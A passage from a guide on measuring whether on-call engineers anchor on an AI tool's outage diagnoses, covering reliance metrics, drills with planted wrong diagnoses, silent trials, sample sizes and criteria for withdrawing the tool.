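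The team needs a rule for deciding when a responder has adopted a diagnosis and when she has abandoned it. For example, she adopts a diagnosis when she states it as the cause without qualification, or tries a repair that makes sense only if it is true. She abandons it when she starts checking or repairing something else and does not go back. The team should also list, before running each scenario, the checks that would distinguish between the possible causes, because almost any check can look useful once the cause is known.

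In the earlier timeline without the procedure, the engineer adopts B at 02:12 and her successor opens the release log at 03:30, so the detour lasts 78 minutes. The first check that can distinguish between the causes comes 80 minutes after the alert, and until then the responders consider only versions of one cause. With the procedure, the engineer compares the two graphs after four minutes, the team considers all three causes, and nobody adopts B.

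Measuring excess adoption requires a comparison group working without the AI, because people make some of the same mistakes on their own, as physicians did in the Spanish consultation study. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also requires a baseline of human decisions made without the AI's influence.

If responders record a view before seeing the AI's diagnosis, the team can also examine what they do when the two differ. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two formulas for this:

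relative AI reliance = switches to a right AI diagnosis / cases where the AI was right and the responder was at first wrong

relative self-reliance = right diagnoses kept / cases where the responder was at first right and the AI was wrong

The invented results below show why a team needs both figures.

| Result | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
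| Switched when the AI was wrong and they were right | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Switched overall | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Relative AI reliance | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Both teams switch 70% of the time, but Team 2 is as likely to switch to a wrong diagnosis as to a right one. The overall switching rate alone would make the teams look identical. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on relying on AI and found that eight reported this rate.

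The two formulas leave out cases where the responder and the AI are both wrong. In the checkout example, an engineer might blame the database before she reads that the AI does too. An older scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe would count her as over-relying on the AI, even though it did not change her mind. The formulas also leave out an engineer who first blames the payment provider and then switches to the AI's wrong answer, the database. The team should record the cause named in each answer, not only whether the answer was right.

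Recording the engineers' first views also lets the team compare its results with what the AI or the engineers would have achieved alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a third benchmark, the best result possible from combining the two sets of judgements. If that result is barely better than the AI's alone, the engineers' first views add little to the AI's diagnoses, and a better display cannot make them add more.

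### Getting the measures from records

Google has a system that turns chat messages, incident notes and typed commands into a single timeline of what responders did, which tools they used and which hypotheses they considered. A small team can do the same by hand for a few incidents. Either way, the timeline omits any cause an engineer dismissed without writing it down. An engineer working alone at night may write almost nothing, so the team should count the checks she ran as well as the causes she named.

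Reviewers of the incident records should not know which display the responder saw. They can work from a copy with the AI's message removed, and two people can code the same incidents to see how often they agree. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the public registration of the ChatGPT trial with physicians in Pakistan, specifies blinded reviewers and a scoring guide meant to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information.

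The team also has to find the true cause of each live incident without relying on the AI. When a Google engineer marks an incident as mitigated, software suggests which actions ended it, and she accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. This saves work, but she could anchor on a wrong suggestion and record it as correct. Google has experts check a varied sample of incidents and uses their labels to correct the automatic ones. To study anchoring, the checkout team should have someone who has not seen the tool's diagnosis review at least the doubtful cases.

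The team must decide in advance how specific a right answer has to be. Google counts a proposed mitigation as correct only if it gives the exact details, such as the program and version to roll back, so "roll back" alone does not count. If the checkout team accepted "something is wrong with the connections" as correct, it would miss the mistake it is trying to measure.

### A drill with right, wrong and missing diagnoses

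In a drill, the team creates the fault, so it knows the true cause. Fogliato and colleagues could not be certain what their X-rays showed, so they relied on the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists. Senja and colleagues created their ten faults in a test system that mirrored their partner company's development environment. The checkout team could do the same with a connection leak, a slow query, a payment failure and other faults that produce similar symptoms.

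Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time. Each engineer works through six scenarios. Four include a correct AI diagnosis, one includes an incorrect diagnosis, and one includes only the gathered data.

| Engineer | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Scenario 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | None | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | None | Right | Right | Right |
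| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | None | Right | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | None | Right |
| 5 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | None |
| 6 | None | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

The engineers draw lots for the rows, and each works through the scenarios in a random order. Every scenario appears once with a wrong diagnosis and once with none, so an unusually hard scenario cannot make the wrong diagnoses look more harmful than they are. Larger teams can repeat the pattern with the next six engineers.

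One in five of the diagnoses shown is wrong, as in real use. People who see many more errors than that, as the physicians in Pakistan did, may become suspicious and so seem less prone to anchoring than they are at work. However, a realistic rate yields only one result about a wrong diagnosis from each engineer.

The best wrong diagnoses to test with are ones the tool has made, since an invented error may be too easy to spot. They should have the same format, length and confidence as the right ones, and their evidence should be genuine, as in the checkout scenario, where the connections really have run out.

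Before the drill, the organisers tell the engineers how often the tool is right and that some diagnoses may be wrong, but not which ones. They also promise not to use the results in performance reviews. Fogliato and colleagues required participants to correctly answer ten questions about the task and the AI's output before starting. A similar test would help the team tell an engineer who anchored from one who misread the display.

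Each scenario needs a time limit, say 45 minutes. If some people are still pursuing the wrong cause when time runs out, the average time spent on it would be misleading, because no one knows how much longer they would have continued. The share of people who abandon the wrong diagnosis within 15 minutes is easier to interpret.

After everyone has finished all the scenarios, the organisers reveal the true causes and the planted errors. They show each engineer her own timeline and ask what made her keep or drop the AI's diagnosis. They wait until the end because doing this after each scenario would make people more careful in the next one. Without this debrief, an engineer might take a false lesson about the database into a real outage.

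### Comparing remedies

A team that changes several things at once cannot tell which of them worked. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with serious errors planted in the recommendations for three. Half the physicians also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three AI models of different families and shown with a traffic light. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about six points. The trial does not show whether the test accuracy, the traffic light rating or the combination helped.

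The checkout team could test two remedies separately and together with four groups:

| Group | Causes appear | Message opens with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At once | The most likely cause |
| 2 | After a provisional view | The most likely cause |
| 3 | At once | A discriminating check |
| 4 | After a provisional view | A discriminating check |

The team measures the effect of the delay by comparing groups 2 and 4 with groups 1 and 3, and the effect of the discriminating check by comparing groups 3 and 4 with groups 1 and 2. Every engineer contributes to both comparisons. The team needs about four times as many people to test whether the two remedies together help more than the sum of their separate effects, if that extra benefit is as large as the effect of one remedy.

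Teams need to test remedies because many do not work. Raees and Papangelis classify seven studies as improving people's reliance on AI, five as making it worse and six as having no clear effect. The successes included making people think before they see the AI's answer and offering a second opinion. Displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so an on-call team may get different results.

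### Running the tool silently

Planted errors belong only in drills. If 100 orders fail every minute during a real outage, a planted error that delays the fix by 45 minutes causes another 4,500 to fail, and customers have not agreed to take part in an experiment. Engineers who learned that their employer had deliberately misled them during an outage would also have good reason to ignore the tool next time.

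The team can study the tool's natural mistakes without showing them to responders. In medicine, a silent trial runs an AI on new patients in real time while hiding its output from clinicians. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicted whether a swollen kidney in an infant was due to a blockage. In earlier testing, the model had ranked a child with a blockage above a child without one 90% of the time. In the silent trial, the figure fell to 50%, no better than chance. The children's ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the developers corrected for this, the figure was 85–91% in two further sets of patients. An incident diagnosis tool that does well on past outages could fail on new ones for similar reasons.

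Silent trials often omit the comparisons that matter most for anchoring. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials, nearly all of which reported technical scores. Far fewer checked the AI's output against what was actually wrong with the patient, and relatively few discussed how people would use the AI. One of the reviewers warns in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.

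*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* notes that hiding an AI's output removes the risk of automation bias. A silent run, in which responders don't see the tool's diagnosis, therefore can't measure that bias on its own. It can supply a baseline if the team saves the tool's first diagnosis and compares it with the cause the responder first suspected. The team can then count how often responders make the same mistakes as the tool without seeing its output.

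To measure the effect of displaying the diagnosis, the team needs live incidents in which responders see it. The team should continue to hide it in a random share of incidents, because a comparison of periods before and after the display was introduced would also reflect changes in staff and software. Hiding the diagnosis is fair to customers as long as the team does not know whether the display helps. Engineers should be able to reveal a hidden diagnosis in an emergency, but the team should still count that incident in the hidden group. Otherwise, the worst incidents would all move into the other group.

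Suppose a team hides the tool's diagnosis from responders in 100 incidents and shows it in another 100, and the tool is wrong in 20 of each. Responders reach its wrong diagnosis six times when it is hidden and 11 times when it is shown. Excess adoption is 25 percentage points, but the true figure could be anywhere from about −5 to 55. A live comparison takes a long time because only the incidents where the tool is wrong, 40 of the 200 here, can be used to measure excess adoption.

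A staged approach from medicine would also suit outage tools. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a silent period and a test of whether users are susceptible to automation bias. It then recommends a limited pilot in which people approve each action and can fall back on another way of working. The checkout team would hold the drill between the silent period and the first live display.

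### How many responders a test needs

Suppose that 40% of responders abandon a wrong diagnosis within 15 minutes with the present display, and the team hopes a new one will raise this to 70%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction if the displays are equally good. Those choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the usual formula for the size of each group:

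(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.40)² = 39.2

The team needs about 40 responders per group, or 80 in all, each facing one wrong diagnosis. A stricter test that statisticians often prefer for small groups requires nearly 50 per group. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a rise from 40% to 55%, takes about 170 per group.

Repeating the exercise with the same people helps less than adding new ones, because someone who checks carefully once will probably do so again. The number of results needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of wrong diagnoses each person faces and r is the correlation between one person's results. If each engineer faces four wrong diagnoses and r is 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The test then needs 76 results per group instead of 40, and 19 engineers could provide them. Engineers who investigate together produce one result between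 them, so a test with teams of three needs about 40 teams, or 120 people, per group.

A tool that is right 80% of the time would produce 80 wrong diagnoses in about 400 live incidents. The team that D'Antonio and Xie studied had 232 tickets in 17 weeks. At that rate, it would take about seven months to reach 400. In practice it would take longer, because one fault could open several tickets and the same eight engineers handled them all.

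### What eight engineers can learn

An organisation with eight on-call engineers cannot reliably compare two displays. With four people in each group, the result would be statistically significant only if everyone using one display succeeded and everyone using the other failed.

A test with eight engineers can still find serious problems. If six of the eight are still pursuing a wrong diagnosis after 15 minutes, the true rate among similar engineers could be anywhere from 35% to 97%, but few managers would be content even with 35%. If all six also failed to open the release log, the team knows what to fix. A good result is less informative, because even if none of the eight is still pursuing a wrong diagnosis after 15 minutes, the true rate could be as high as 37%.

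A small team should therefore use the drill more to find causes of trouble than to estimate a rate. The timelines may show that everyone trusts a particular graph, or that the check that would distinguish between the possible diagnoses takes ten minutes because nobody has the right permissions. Exact times also give more information than a yes or no at 15 minutes. Several small companies that use the same tool could run the same scenarios and combine their results.

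### Keeping, changing or withdrawing the display

The drill measures how much time a team saves when the tool's diagnosis is right and loses when it is wrong, but it can't show how often the tool is wrong in practice, because the organisers chose that rate. The silent run measures the real error rate. With both results, the team can work out whether the tool is above break-even accuracy.

The team should agree on its criteria before it sees the results, or people who like the tool will find reasons to keep it. These would suit the checkout team:

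| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The display saves time on average, and at least 70% of responders abandon a wrong diagnosis within 15 minutes | Keep it |
| It saves time on average, but fewer than 70% abandon a wrong diagnosis in that time | Change the timing or put a discriminating check first, then test again |
| More than a quarter of responders reject correct diagnoses | Show the tool's record on similar alerts and link to the decisive evidence |
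| Nearly all the long detours involve one kind of fault | Withhold the diagnosis for that kind of fault |
| It adds time on average, or has led to a permanent loss that a change of display would not prevent | Withdraw it and show only the gathered data |

The percentages are a matter of judgement, and a company whose mistakes are harder to reverse should be stricter. If a display has caused serious harm, a small team should withdraw it without waiting for statistical significance, since the engineers will still have the data.

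Somebody also has to be responsible for the decision. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, finds repeated calls in papers for clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring a tool, but little direct evidence of how hospitals do these things. The checkout team therefore has no proven rules to copy.

A decision to keep the display applies only to the version the team tested. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation whenever the model, its instructions, its sources of knowledge or the interface changes. Suppliers may update their models several times a year, so repeating the full drill each time would be impractical. The team can instead rerun the tool on saved incidents after every update, and repeat the drill when the tool's accuracy or the look of its messages has changed noticeably. Each repeat will need new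 scenarios, because engineers who remember the connection leak will open the release log straight away.
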